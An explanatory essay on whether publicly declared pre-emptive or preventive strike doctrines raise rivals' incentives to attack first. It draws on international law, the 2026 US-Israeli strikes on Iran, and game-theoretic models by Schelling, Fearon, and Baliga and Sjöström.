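# Whether declared pre-emptive strike doctrines make rivals more likely to attack first

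## What a pre-emptive strike doctrine claims

A pre-emptive strike doctrine is a state's public claim that it may use force against an enemy before that enemy has attacked it. The United States made such a claim in its 2002 national security strategy, and other governments, including North Korea's, have since made their own. People who study war disagree about how these doctrines affect rivals. A rival may grow cautious and avoid any troop movement that could look like preparation for an attack, or it may conclude that its enemy will strike early in the next crisis and decide to strike first.

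Both expectations appeared in the legal argument over the war that Israel and the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's legal adviser, defended the attack that April in a statement that the Jewish Virtual Library hosts as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that a state need not wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, and that any contrary rule "would undermine deterrence and reward aggression". Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) counters that states would have an incentive to go to war first if they could lawfully attack whenever both sides expect war and the first blow brings an advantage. Neither text offers evidence about how rivals have behaved. They also differ over what the striking state is claiming, because governments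 use "pre-emptive" for two different kinds of attack.

### Striking first and striking sooner

A pre-emptive strike is an attack meant to forestall an enemy attack believed to be imminent. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. Egyptian forces had massed in the Sinai, Israeli leaders expected a coordinated Arab assault, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the Arab air forces before that assault could come. A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, when no attack is imminent. The standard case is Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, on 7 June 1981. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, but Israel feared the reactor might one day help it build one.

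RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study that the US Air Force commissioned, distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive attacks by motive. A pre-emptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. The two therefore need different intelligence. Before a pre-emptive strike, leaders must assess forces that already exist, which is fairly straightforward, and judge whether the enemy has decided to use them, which is hard because armies also mobilise to bluff or to defend themselves. Before a preventive strike, leaders must forecast what the enemy will be able to do years later. They seldom have specific intelligence about what it will want by then, so they rely on general beliefs about the regime or about rising powers. In 1914, German leaders overestimated Russia's industrial growth, and their belief that it would soon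 make Russia too strong to beat helped push them into war.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into either pre-emption or prevention. At Osirak the danger was distant, but Israel believed it would soon lose its chance to remove it, so it acted under the time pressure normally associated with pre-emption. Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt is a textbook case of pre-emption, but it is also disputed. Menachem Begin, who sat in the Israeli cabinet that June and later became prime minister, said in a speech that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that President Nasser was about to attack (reposted on a blog as *Excerpts from Begin Speech*, 2018). "We decided to attack him," he said, though he still called the war one of self-defence. Chatham House treats the same attack as justified by an imminent, large-scale Egyptian offensive. People still disagree about Nasser's intentions decades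 later, so a government with only days to decide will often have to guess whether a rival is about to attack.

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, still thought the distinction between pre-emption and prevention was sharp. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007), he argued that pre-emption is uncontroversial because the enemy has already decided on war by then, and that the dispute is over prevention, which he called "shooting on suspicion".

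Governments have a motive to call preventive attacks pre-emptive, because pre-emption has the better reputation. The US and British governments called the 2003 invasion of Iraq pre-emptive, although RAND points out that the word would have fitted only if Iraq had seemed poised to attack. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2026, Israel's defence minister announced a "pre-emptive attack". *Israel and US launch strikes on Iran* (Stewart, Hafezi and AlaaElDin, 2026), a Reuters report from the same day, also quoted an Israeli defence official who said that the two allies had planned the operation for months and fixed the date weeks before. On that official's account, they were not racing to strike before Iran did.

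The American justification changed over time. In early March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the threat was imminent because Israel was going to attack Iran and Iran would then hit American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) disputes this argument. The argument depends on two uncertain predictions, one about Israel and one about Iran. If Washington had put each at 80 per cent, the chance of an Iranian attack by that route would have been 64 per cent. The article's more serious objection is that the United States was helping to plan the Israeli strike, and a state cannot claim self-defence against the response to an attack it is taking part in. In his late April statement, Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" because it was already in an armed conflict with Iran that had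 never ended.

### What the law allows

The legal argument starts with an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show that its need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", with no time to deliberate, and that it had done no more than that need required. Lawyers still call this the Caroline test. It requires necessity, meaning that nothing short of force would do, and, on the usual reading, imminence, meaning that the attack is about to happen.

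Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others argue that the inherent right already included the Caroline rule and that the Charter left it in place. The United States has long taken this view. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a defence of the 2026 strikes, quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, under which states may act against imminent attacks. A more permissive school would let a state remove a threat well before it is imminent. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) sets out the full range of views and concludes that Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 were not lawful self-defence.

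The UN Security Council rejected the permissive view in the case of the Osirak raid. Its *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, and the Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), the United States reasoned at the time that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another is not by itself a sufficient ground for defensive force. That reasoning is difficult to reconcile with the footnote in which Rubinstein defended a "disabling strike" before a hostile state has obtained a nuclear weapon.

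The permissive view has a more careful defender in Thomas Oakley, a retired military lawyer. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) he argued that readers of Webster have fastened on the wrong word, and that the test is really about necessity, with imminence as one consideration among several. He would require a state to show three things before it strikes:

- an adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack, or measures tantamount to one;
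- the alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable;
- competent intelligence indicates that an armed response is needed now.

If an adversary will soon be too well protected to be attacked, a state may reach the point of last resort, and so meet the last condition, before the adversary's own attack is imminent.

Most international lawyers do not seem persuaded, at least about Iran. In the first days of the 2026 war, an article at Just Security reported a broad consensus forming that the strikes went beyond Article 51. Some disagree. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* finds that the strikes of June 2025 did meet the imminence criterion, based partly on Israeli intelligence about a planned Iranian attack. Gray thought the legal debate largely irrelevant. He accepted the permissive reading and admitted that it effectively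 leaves no legal constraint on a state's resort to force.

Under Webster's rule, a rival knows it can keep itself safe by not preparing an attack. Under Oakley's, it may have to stop growing stronger, which few governments will do, and it cannot easily tell when its enemy will decide that the chance to act is running out. A doctrine of prevention therefore gives the rival much more to fear than a doctrine of pre-emption, even when both go by the same name.

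### Declarations, plans and capabilities

A declared doctrine is what a state says in public about when it would use force. The state's operational plans are its secret arrangements for doing so, such as the targets, the timing and who may give the order. Its capability is what its forces could do, regardless of what it has said or planned. These three need not agree. RAND observed that the American strategy of 2002 named no class of threat that the United States would always strike. The United States then invaded Iraq but handled North Korea's nuclear programme quite differently. In October 1973 Israel considered a pre-emptive attack on Egypt and decided against it, because the political harm outweighed the military gain. Stewart and colleagues reported that by February 2026 Iran had heard repeated public warnings that the United States and Israel would strike again if it pressed ahead with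 its nuclear and missile programmes. Iran could infer from those warnings roughly what might provoke an attack, but not that a date had already been set while its diplomats were still negotiating.

Any one of the three can frighten a rival on its own. Russia's growing strength was enough to alarm Berlin before 1914, without a Russian declaration. Rubinstein's statement draws on all three in making the case against Iran. He cited Iran's missile and drone capabilities, press reports that Iran, like its opponents, was planning for more fighting if diplomacy failed, and decades of public calls for Israel's destruction, which he read as "assertions of foreign policy objectives, not mere political slogans". Those calls were threats rather than a doctrine of striking first, but his use of them shows that governments do hold hostile public statements against the states that make them.

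A state can keep the option of striking first without announcing it. Gray believed that preventive war is occasionally necessary, but he advised the United States not to talk as if it had a doctrine of prevention. Anyone who blames a declaration for a rival's behaviour therefore has to show that the declaration added to the fear that the state's missiles had already caused.

### Two ways a threshold can fall

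The claim that a doctrine lowers a rival's threshold for attack can mean two things. The doctrine may lower the rival's strike threshold, which is the estimated probability of being attacked above which the rival prefers to strike first (derived in the next section). Or it may leave the strike threshold unchanged but lower the rival's evidence threshold, which is how strong a warning must be to push the rival's estimate past the strike threshold.

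A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose a government's strike threshold is 50 per cent, meaning it will strike only if it thinks an attack is more likely than not. In an ordinary week, it puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent. Its satellites then detect the rival's missile launchers leaving their bases, which is four times as likely before an attack as at other times. The sighting multiplies the odds of an attack by four, from 1:9 (10 per cent) to 4:9 (about 31 per cent). This is still below the threshold, so the government does not strike.

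If the rival acquires weapons that would make its first strike far more damaging, the government may lower its strike threshold from 50 to 30 per cent, and seeing the same launchers would then lead it to attack. The government could also attack with its threshold still at 50 per cent if the rival announced that it would strike first in a crisis. If that announcement raised the government's initial estimate of the chance of attack from 10 to 25 per cent, seeing the launchers would raise it further to about 57 per cent, which is above the threshold.

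An outsider who saw only the launchers and the attack could not tell which change caused the attack, but the remedies differ. Missiles that can survive a first strike make waiting safer and so raise the strike threshold, while a hotline or advance notice of exercises helps a government read a warning correctly.

Arguments over doctrine are often implicitly about how much evidence a strike requires. The Pentagon's dictionary, as quoted by RAND, defined a pre-emptive attack as one made on "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent enemy attack, a standard few warnings would meet. Gray thought that intelligence for a preventive war need only be "good enough". *Doctrine or Doctrinaire* (Eckert and Mofidi, 2004) prefaces its critique of American policy with the views of the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel. He held that a nation may anticipate an enemy's designs but must not attack on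 "vague and uncertain suspicions", because it might become the unjust aggressor itself.

### What there is to strike in an AI project

Some analysts now extend the preventive argument from reactors to artificial intelligence, and discuss whether a state might disable a rival's most advanced AI project before it succeeds. Such a project uses a very large number of specialised chips, housed in data centres that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Engineers use the chips for training runs, which can last for months and produce the model's weights, the numbers that store what the system has learned. An attacker can bomb a data centre, cut its power or corrupt a training run, but the weights are a computer file, and a copy kept elsewhere would survive.

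## How fear of being struck first becomes a reason to strike first

A government that does not want war may still attack if it thinks its rival is about to. If the rival thinks the same way, each government's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot first if he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to.

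Schelling called the problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each side's fear of being struck increases the other's, until either may strike even though neither wanted war. He asked whether this could happen to two governments that reason correctly, or only to governments that panic. The answer depends on when a single government would find it better to strike than to wait.

### The strike threshold

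Suppose two states in a crisis must each strike or wait, without knowing what the other will do. If both wait, there is peace and neither loses anything. A state that strikes a waiting rival loses F, because even a successful war takes lives, money and goodwill. A state that waits while its rival strikes loses S. If both strike at once, each loses B.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
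| State waits | 0 | S |
| State strikes | F | B |

Let q be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will strike. If the state waits, it pays S with probability q and otherwise nothing, so its expected cost is qS. If it strikes, its expected cost is qB + (1 − q)F. Striking is cheaper when qB + (1 − q)F < qS, which rearranges to F < q(F + S − B). The state therefore prefers to strike once q exceeds

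q* = F / (F + S − B)

In this strike threshold, F is what a state loses by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful, and S − B is what it loses by waiting for a rival that was going to attack. Schelling gave the same rule in terms of odds, that a state should hold back as long as the odds of an attack are lower than F divided by S − B.

If F is 40, S is 100 and B is 70, the threshold is 40/70, so the state strikes only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 57 per cent. These values, and all the probabilities in the examples that follow, are hypothetical.

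Now suppose the state moves its missiles into submarines, where an attacker cannot easily find them. A surprise attack would hurt it less, so S falls from 100 to 80 and the threshold rises to 40/50, or 0.80. The state can then wait through much worse alarms without striking. Its rival also has less reason to strike, because a first strike would no longer prevent retaliation. Any technology that helped an attacker find the submarines, including AI, would lower both thresholds again.

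Schelling therefore judged a nuclear force by how much of it would survive an attack. He reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack could be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. He also concluded that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before people, an idea many find perverse. Missiles that can destroy cities but not the enemy's missiles give their owner no reason to strike first, unlike missiles accurate enough to disarm the enemy.

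### How strong a warning must be

In the earlier example, seeing missile launchers leave their bases multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by four. Statisticians call that multiplier the warning's likelihood ratio, and they call this way of updating the odds Bayes' rule. A state with a higher initial estimate therefore needs a weaker warning to push it past its strike threshold, and a rival's declared doctrine can raise that estimate.

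A threshold of 57 per cent corresponds to odds of 4:3. A state starting with an estimate of 2 per cent, or odds of 1:49, needs a warning with a likelihood ratio of about 65 to reach that threshold. A state starting at 10 per cent, or odds of 1:9, needs a ratio of only 12. Suppose both states receive a radar report with a ratio of 20. The first state raises its estimate to 29 per cent and waits. The second raises its estimate to 69 per cent and strikes, although it faces the same potential losses and has seen the same report.

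Survivable forces also raise the amount of evidence needed to justify a strike. If the strike threshold is 80 per cent, the required ratios are 196 and 36, and neither state would act on the report.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

The calculation so far treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. Schelling modelled what happens when both sides know this. He gave each of two players a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, an accident or a hidden desire for war. With the payoffs he chose, the strike threshold is 50 per cent.

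If each player has a 20 per cent chance of attacking in this way, both wait, because neither risk is large enough to justify an attack. Both players can see this, so neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. If one player's chance is 80 per cent, the other attacks to forestall it, and the more dangerous player foresees this and attacks as well. Between calculating players who know the risks, then, the danger either stays where it began or jumps to certainty, rather than rising gradually.

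Schelling found that a spiral can return if fear changes how likely a player is to attack without settling its decision. A nervous householder, for example, becomes more likely to shoot as he becomes more frightened. For governments, warning systems matter more. A radar crew can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber. A government that demands less evidence before it responds will miss fewer attacks, but it will also launch on more false alarms. Even a calm government may decide to accept that risk when the danger of a surprise attack rises. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

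A simple equation captures the loop. Let a be the chance that each side would attack for reasons other than fear of the other. Let b measure how strongly each side reacts, so that a rise of 10 points in the rival's probability of attacking raises its own by 10b points. If the two sides are alike, the probability that each attacks settles where

q = a + bq

which gives q = a/(1 − b). With a at 0.05 and b at 0.5, the estimate goes from 5 per cent to 7.5, then to 8.75, and settles at 10 per cent. Fear has doubled the danger but left it well below the threshold of 57 per cent. With b at 0.92, the estimate settles at 62.5 per cent, above the threshold. It gets there slowly, passing 57 per cent only at about the thirtieth step, but from then on each side would choose to strike deliberately.

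In this example the loop leads to a deliberate attack only if b exceeds 0.91, which means each side must pass on nearly all of the danger it perceives. If a were 20 per cent, a b of just over 0.65 would be enough. Mutual fear is therefore most dangerous between states that already have other reasons to expect an attack. Survivable forces would help here as well by raising the strike threshold. If the threshold were 80 per cent, a danger that settled at 62.5 per cent would still be below it.

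Both governments would be safer if both demanded more evidence before responding, but neither can check how long the other would wait for it. Schelling therefore suggested that a government might be wise to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can do business only when both locks are in place.

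### Hidden motives and the security dilemma

Unlike Schelling's calculating players, real governments have to guess how dangerous their rivals are, and this uncertainty can produce a spiral even when leaders are calm and warning systems work. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) show this in *Causes of War*, a survey of formal theories of war, using a model in which each state knows what it would lose by attacking but not what its rival would lose. A few states would attack whatever they expected the rival to do, while the rest would prefer peace but would attack if they expected to be attacked.

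Among the states that prefer peace, those with the least to lose by attacking are almost willing to attack anyway, so a small chance of facing a true aggressor is enough to make them attack. Their readiness to attack increases the danger to states with slightly more to lose, which then decide to attack too. This continues until every state attacks, even if the chance of meeting a true aggressor was close to zero. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people must suspect everyone because they cannot tell the wicked from the righteous.

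The result depends on the strong assumption that every state would strike first if it feared attack enough. If some states would never strike first, their restraint reassures others, and the cascade can stop before it reaches every state.

The steps a state takes to defend itself also make its rivals less safe, because troops preparing to defend a border look much like troops preparing to cross it. This problem, known as the security dilemma, makes it hard for states to show that they are peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström extend their model so that only a state that has mobilised can attack. If aggressors are rare enough, some peaceful states take the risk of not mobilising, which proves their good intentions and keeps the peace unless the rival is an aggressor. Peaceful states with less to lose from attacking mobilise as a precaution. When two of these states face each other, each sees that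 the other has mobilised and attacks.

### When fear produces caution

In all these cases, a state becomes more willing to attack when it expects its rival to attack. Economists call such actions strategic complements. In the cost table, this requires S to be larger than B, so that a state that is sure it will be attacked does better by striking too. If a state would rather give way than fight an aggressive rival, more fear makes it more cautious, and its actions are strategic substitutes.

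The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. Suppose that two states can each seize a disputed territory. If only one moves, it gains 20 and the other loses 50. If both move, they fight a war and each loses 70. Moving is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival will also move is below 50 per cent, and above that figure fear of the rival is a reason to hold back.

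In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) conclude that fear in a territorial dispute makes each side more aggressive if war would do fairly little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and more cautious otherwise. The cautious case fits a common view of the Cold War as a series of games of chicken, in which war would have been so destructive that each side expected the other to yield. Baliga and Sjöström cite the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who backed the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently because he was convinced the United States would not risk a major war over it.

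The model assumes that a state can avoid war by conceding, so it does not show that nuclear weapons always make frightened states cautious. A state that expects a surprise attack may be unable to concede, because the missiles may arrive before anyone has made a demand. Baliga and Sjöström note that if states feared such attacks, high costs of war and large first-mover advantages could cause fear to lead to aggression.

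A threat that restrains a rival in a game of chicken can provoke a rival that fears a surprise attack. Governments can misjudge which situation they are in. Before 1914, many people in Germany and Britain believed that war favoured the attacker, but trench warfare favoured the defender.

### Weapons that deter and frighten

New weapons can make a state less tempted to attack a peaceful rival but more tempted to strike a hostile one first. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008 working paper; final version 2010) models the two temptations separately. The predatory incentive is what a state would gain by attacking a rival that was going to remain peaceful. The pre-emptive incentive, S − B in the cost table, is what a state would save by attacking instead of waiting when the rival was going to attack.

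If both sides know exactly how much peace is worth, only the predatory incentive determines whether peace can last. More weapons then always help, because they make war worse for the attacker. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then let each side form its own estimate of the value of peace. Neither side can now be certain what the other will do, so each has to consider what would happen if it waited and the other struck. The pre-emptive incentive therefore affects the outcome, even when the two estimates differ only slightly. Two equally armed states stay at peace only if F is greater than S − B, which means the strike threshold must be above one half.

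With F at 40, S at 100 and B at 70, peace passes this test. If both states then acquire weapons that raise these costs to 50, 150 and 90, the strike threshold falls from 57 to 45 per cent, because the new weapons add the most harm for a side that is struck while waiting. If the weapons become so destructive that the costs are 900, 1,000 and 990, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. Adding weapons can therefore endanger or protect peace, depending on how destructive they are.

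Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this result to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting each other while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They built the model with that contrast in mind, so the contrast cannot count as a test of it. The reassuring result for nuclear weapons also assumes that it hardly matters who strikes first once both sides have very large arsenals. Schelling worried that it might matter a great deal if a first strike could destroy the other side's missiles before launch.

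In the same model, peace can hold between unequal states under conditions in which equal states would fight. A much stronger state loses little by waiting, and a much weaker one gains little by striking first, so neither has much reason to pre-empt. The weaker state still needs enough weapons to deter an unprovoked attack.

### Divided governments and long crises

These models mostly treat each state as a single person who decides once, though Schelling knew that governments do not work this way. He wrote that the people involved in a crisis differ in their values and in how they read the enemy, and that the decision may depend on who is in the room or on an officer acting on delegated authority.

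A gradual spiral is easier to explain if more than one person decides whether to attack. Suppose that a cabinet votes on the decision and its members have different thresholds for striking. As the apparent danger grows, more members favour an attack, and a chance event such as an absence is more likely to produce a majority for it. The government then becomes gradually readier to attack, as the nervous householder does, even if each member follows a fixed rule. The effect depends on who has to agree, and a government that required unanimity would be harder to push into war.

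The assumption that each state decides only once is harder to defend, because a state that waits can often strike later. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that remain completely stable despite a first-strike advantage, and identified four general conditions that ensure this stability. A first-strike advantage alone is therefore not enough to make war likely.

However, a long crisis can give a player reason to attack even when the risk on each turn is low. Schelling also let his players move in turn, and found that their choice depended on the total risk over the turns still to come. A 5 per cent chance of an irrational attack on each of 17 turns gives a 58 per cent chance of at least one, just over the threshold in the earlier example. A player who expected 17 more such turns would therefore have reason to attack at once.

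Repeated dealings can encourage restraint. In a two-period example of their territorial game, Baliga and Sjöström find that far-sighted players make no challenge in the first period, because a rival that loses land then will be more aggressive in the second. Players who ignored the future would each challenge with 20 per cent probability. This restraint depends on the loser surviving to retaliate. James Fearon, an American political scientist, pointed out that the prospect of future dealings cannot keep the peace between two gunslingers if the one shot in the back will never shoot again.

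### How a first-strike advantage narrows the range of bargains

Because war is costly, there is normally some settlement that both states in a dispute would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that first-strike advantages are part of the reason states sometimes fail to negotiate one.

Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. If each has an even chance of winning no matter who attacks first, A expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war and will accept any share above that. B also expects 0.4, so it will let A have any share below 0.6. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than war.

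Now suppose that attacking first raises a state's chance of winning to 55 per cent. Each state can then expect 0.45 from an attack, so A's share must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, which is half the previous range of workable bargains. If attacking first raises the chance of winning to 65 per cent, each state expects 0.55 from an attack, and no division of the territory can give both that much. Settlements that both would prefer to war still exist, since they cannot both have the advantage of going first. But whatever they agreed, at least one would do better by breaking the agreement with a surprise attack, and no higher authority would stop it.

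Fearon's argument applies when attacking first improves a state's chance of winning. He distinguishes this from military technology that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, though people also describe such technology as favouring the offence. It may make war less attractive to states that care most about survival, and may widen the range of bargains acceptable to both sides.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often remove every possible bargain. Before July 1914, the European powers were at peace even though they already had the weapons they then used. Even in the crisis, their leaders worried about military first-strike advantages only late, and the political disadvantages of attacking first weighed against those advantages to the end. Fearon thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage aggravates other causes of war. States that are already hiding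 their strength or bluffing about their resolve are more likely to miss a bargain when the range of possible bargains is narrow.

Fearon was also sceptical of Schelling's problem in its pure form, in which neither side would attack unless it expected the other to. He thought two states in that position could easily resolve it by talking. His objection is persuasive if each knows the other prefers peace, but in the Hobbesian trap neither knows this, and an aggressor planning a surprise attack would offer the same assurances as a peaceful state. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that talks can improve the outcome, but that states generally cannot avoid the trap without a binding peace treaty.

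Fearon argued that in 1914, because leaders believed that striking first gave a large advantage, a few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit Germany, Austria and Russia to war. If the leaders had believed that defence had the advantage, he argued, there would have been more settlements that both sides preferred to fighting, and the same signals might not have ruled them all out.

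## What a public declaration changes

Publicly declaring a pre-emptive strike doctrine could matter in four ways. It could make a rival think an attack is more likely, or show the rival which lines to avoid crossing. It could also commit the declaring government to certain budgets and plans, and give other governments a precedent to cite. Many people dismiss declarations because a rival with reconnaissance satellites can count missiles and bombers for itself, and so has reason to worry before anyone announces a doctrine. Narang and Panda (2021) concede in *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use* that America's adversaries care more about what it can do with nuclear weapons than about what it says.

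### Four effects of speaking

In the earlier example, a rival's announcement that it would strike first in a crisis raised a government's estimate of the chance of attack from 10 to 25 per cent. The odds rose from 1:9 to 1:3, so the government assumed that a state that meant to strike first was three times as likely to say so as a state that did not (a likelihood ratio of 3). That assumption may be wrong, because a peaceful state might make the same claim to scare off an attacker, and a state planning a surprise attack has good reason to keep quiet. If both kinds of state were equally likely to make the announcement, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 10 per cent.

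A government can also make a crisis safer by announcing what would trigger its attack. Suppose it says it will attack only if enemy crews start fuelling their missiles. The rival can leave the missiles unfuelled, and may then have less to fear than from an enemy that has said nothing. This works only if the rival can hold back without too great a disadvantage and believes that doing so will prevent an attack.

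Ministers who have announced a doctrine may buy the weapons it calls for, and may worry about looking weak if they hold back in a crisis. Keller and Mitchell, in *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, describe an opposing pressure, which is that a democratic government with a declared policy of preventive force has to justify each use of it in public. RAND doubted that such declarations guide military planners much, because published strategies are too vague for planners, who need to know which enemy they might strike and in what circumstances.

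Even without a declaration, armed forces can also plan for a first strike that their government has not adopted as policy. After 1967 the Israeli armed forces assumed that their next war would begin with another first strike, despite warnings from political leaders. RAND notes that when the government chose not to strike first in October 1973, Israel had to improvise much of its defence.

The effect on other governments is the most disputed. Keller and Mitchell quote the political scientist Mohammed Ayoob, who argued that justifications repeated often enough change what states expect of one another. RAND expected an indirect effect rather than simple imitation of the United States. It reasoned that international disapproval discourages preventive attacks, and that American endorsement would weaken this disapproval and give every country less reason to hold back. Gray thought this fear was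 almost certainly exaggerated, since states "scarcely need foreign examples" before they defend themselves forcefully.

### The case for declaring and the case against

The strongest argument for a public doctrine is that it may deter an enemy who would otherwise gamble on an attack. Such a government may believe that it can safely mass its troops and choose when to attack. If its rival has declared a readiness to strike first, it must expect to lose forces while it prepares, and so may never begin. A precise declaration also makes the enemy less likely to cross a line unknowingly.

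The case also involves allies. Narang and Panda argue that allies care a great deal about American nuclear declarations because the allies' existence may depend on them. *No First Use Threatening Alliance Cohesion, Assurance and Non-Proliferation* (Dodge and Payne, 2024) cites former US defence secretary William Perry's warning that allies would feel they had to provide their own deterrence if Washington ignored their concerns. When the Biden administration consulted allies about its nuclear policy, many of them objected strongly to any promise not to use nuclear weapons first, according to *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* (Mount, 2024). Pacific Forum (2025) warns that such a promise might embolden China to start a war over Taiwan and make North Korea far more aggressive towards the South.

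These arguments defend the option of using nuclear weapons first, for example to stop a conventional invasion, and they do not fully apply to a doctrine of pre-emption. An ally that borders the target may fear a pre-emptive strike. RAND judged that starting a war to forestall a North Korean attack would seem even less acceptable to South Korea than to the United States, because South Korea would expect heavy losses.

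Critics of first-use threats worry about how a frightened enemy will react. *It's Time for a U.S. No First Use Nuclear Policy* warns that current deterrence policies could lead the United States into nuclear war with North Korea, Russia or China through miscalculation or accident. Lanoszka and Scherer (2017), in *Nuclear ambiguity, no-first-use, and crisis stability in asymmetric crises*, identify three mechanisms in the critics' argument: a downward spiral, an accidental war, and pressure on the weaker side to use its weapons before it loses them. The critics' evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, when, after American nuclear threats, Saddam Hussein gave his commanders advance authority to use chemical weapons.

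Lanoszka and Scherer reply that each mechanism is logically inconsistent and that the critics have misread the Iraqi case. They limit their argument to crises in which one side has overwhelming conventional superiority. Iraq is a poor test of the nuclear threats' effect in any case, because Saddam also faced a conventional assault that might cut him off from his commanders. That gave him reason to delegate authority whatever Washington said about nuclear weapons.

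Governments also seldom provide the clarity that the case for declaring depends on. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) observes that they tend to keep their nuclear statements and actions ambiguous. A state may wrongly dismiss a threat and end up in a catastrophic war, or believe a bluff and give in needlessly. Mount cites the Trump administration, which said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to "non-nuclear strategic attacks". Officials then gave contradictory accounts of what these were, including whether cyberattacks counted.

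### The American strategy of 2002

American law requires the president to send Congress a report on national security strategy, which usually attracts little attention, but President George W. Bush's report of September 2002 was an exception. In it, a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, his administration announced that the United States would act against some threats "before they are fully formed". It said the case for acting was compelling "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". As RAND explains, the administration thought deterrence unreliable against terrorists who sought martyrdom and against reckless "rogue states" with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

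Lawyers had traditionally judged an attack imminent when preparations for it were visible, such as an army massing at a border. The administration argued that its new enemies would give no such signs, and that the concept of an imminent threat had to be adapted to their capabilities and aims. A hostile government might therefore become a target because of the weapons it sought and the kind of regime it was.

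Officials blurred the standard further as they argued for war with Iraq. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, used "preemptive" and "preventive" almost interchangeably, and the administration spoke of "gathering" threats. Keller and Mitchell found that a second White House paper, published two months after the strategy, did little to explain when the United States would strike. They cite Henry Laver's warning that such loose language could lead potential enemies to speed up their weapons programmes in response to an American threat that might not exist.

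The ideas in the 2002 strategy were not new. Keller and Mitchell trace them through a Pentagon draft of 1992 and a think-tank report of 2000, and RAND notes that earlier American governments had quietly considered striking first. The new element was openness, so rivals' reactions could show the effect of a public declaration, but only for the six months before American troops invaded Iraq in March 2003. After that, rivals were responding to the invasion as well.

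By the end of 2003, according to RAND, Israel, North Korea, China, Australia and Japan had also said that they would consider striking potential enemies first in some circumstances. John Howard, Australia's prime minister, said in December 2002 that he would act against terrorists in a neighbouring country if they were about to attack Australia, and several Asian governments protested. India's external affairs minister, Yashwant Sinha, said in April 2003 that India had a better case for pre-emptive action against Pakistan than the United States had against Iraq, a comparison Washington rejected.

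Russian officials argued for years over how much to say publicly about striking first. Sergei Ivanov, the defence minister, said in October 2003 that Russia could not rule out the preventive use of force. In 2009 Nikolai Patrushev, the head of Russia's Security Council, said that the next military doctrine would allow for preventive nuclear strikes, but the version Moscow published in February 2010 contained no such provision. Moscow approved a separate, secret document on nuclear deterrence at the same time, so outsiders could not tell whether Russia had dropped the idea. In December 2022 President Vladimir Putin suggested that Russia might adopt the American concept of a disarming strike.

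These statements show that some governments used the American precedent, but not that it made anyone attack. India cited the Iraq war but did not strike Pakistan. Australia had its own reasons to fear terrorism after the October 2002 Bali bombing, which killed 88 Australians.

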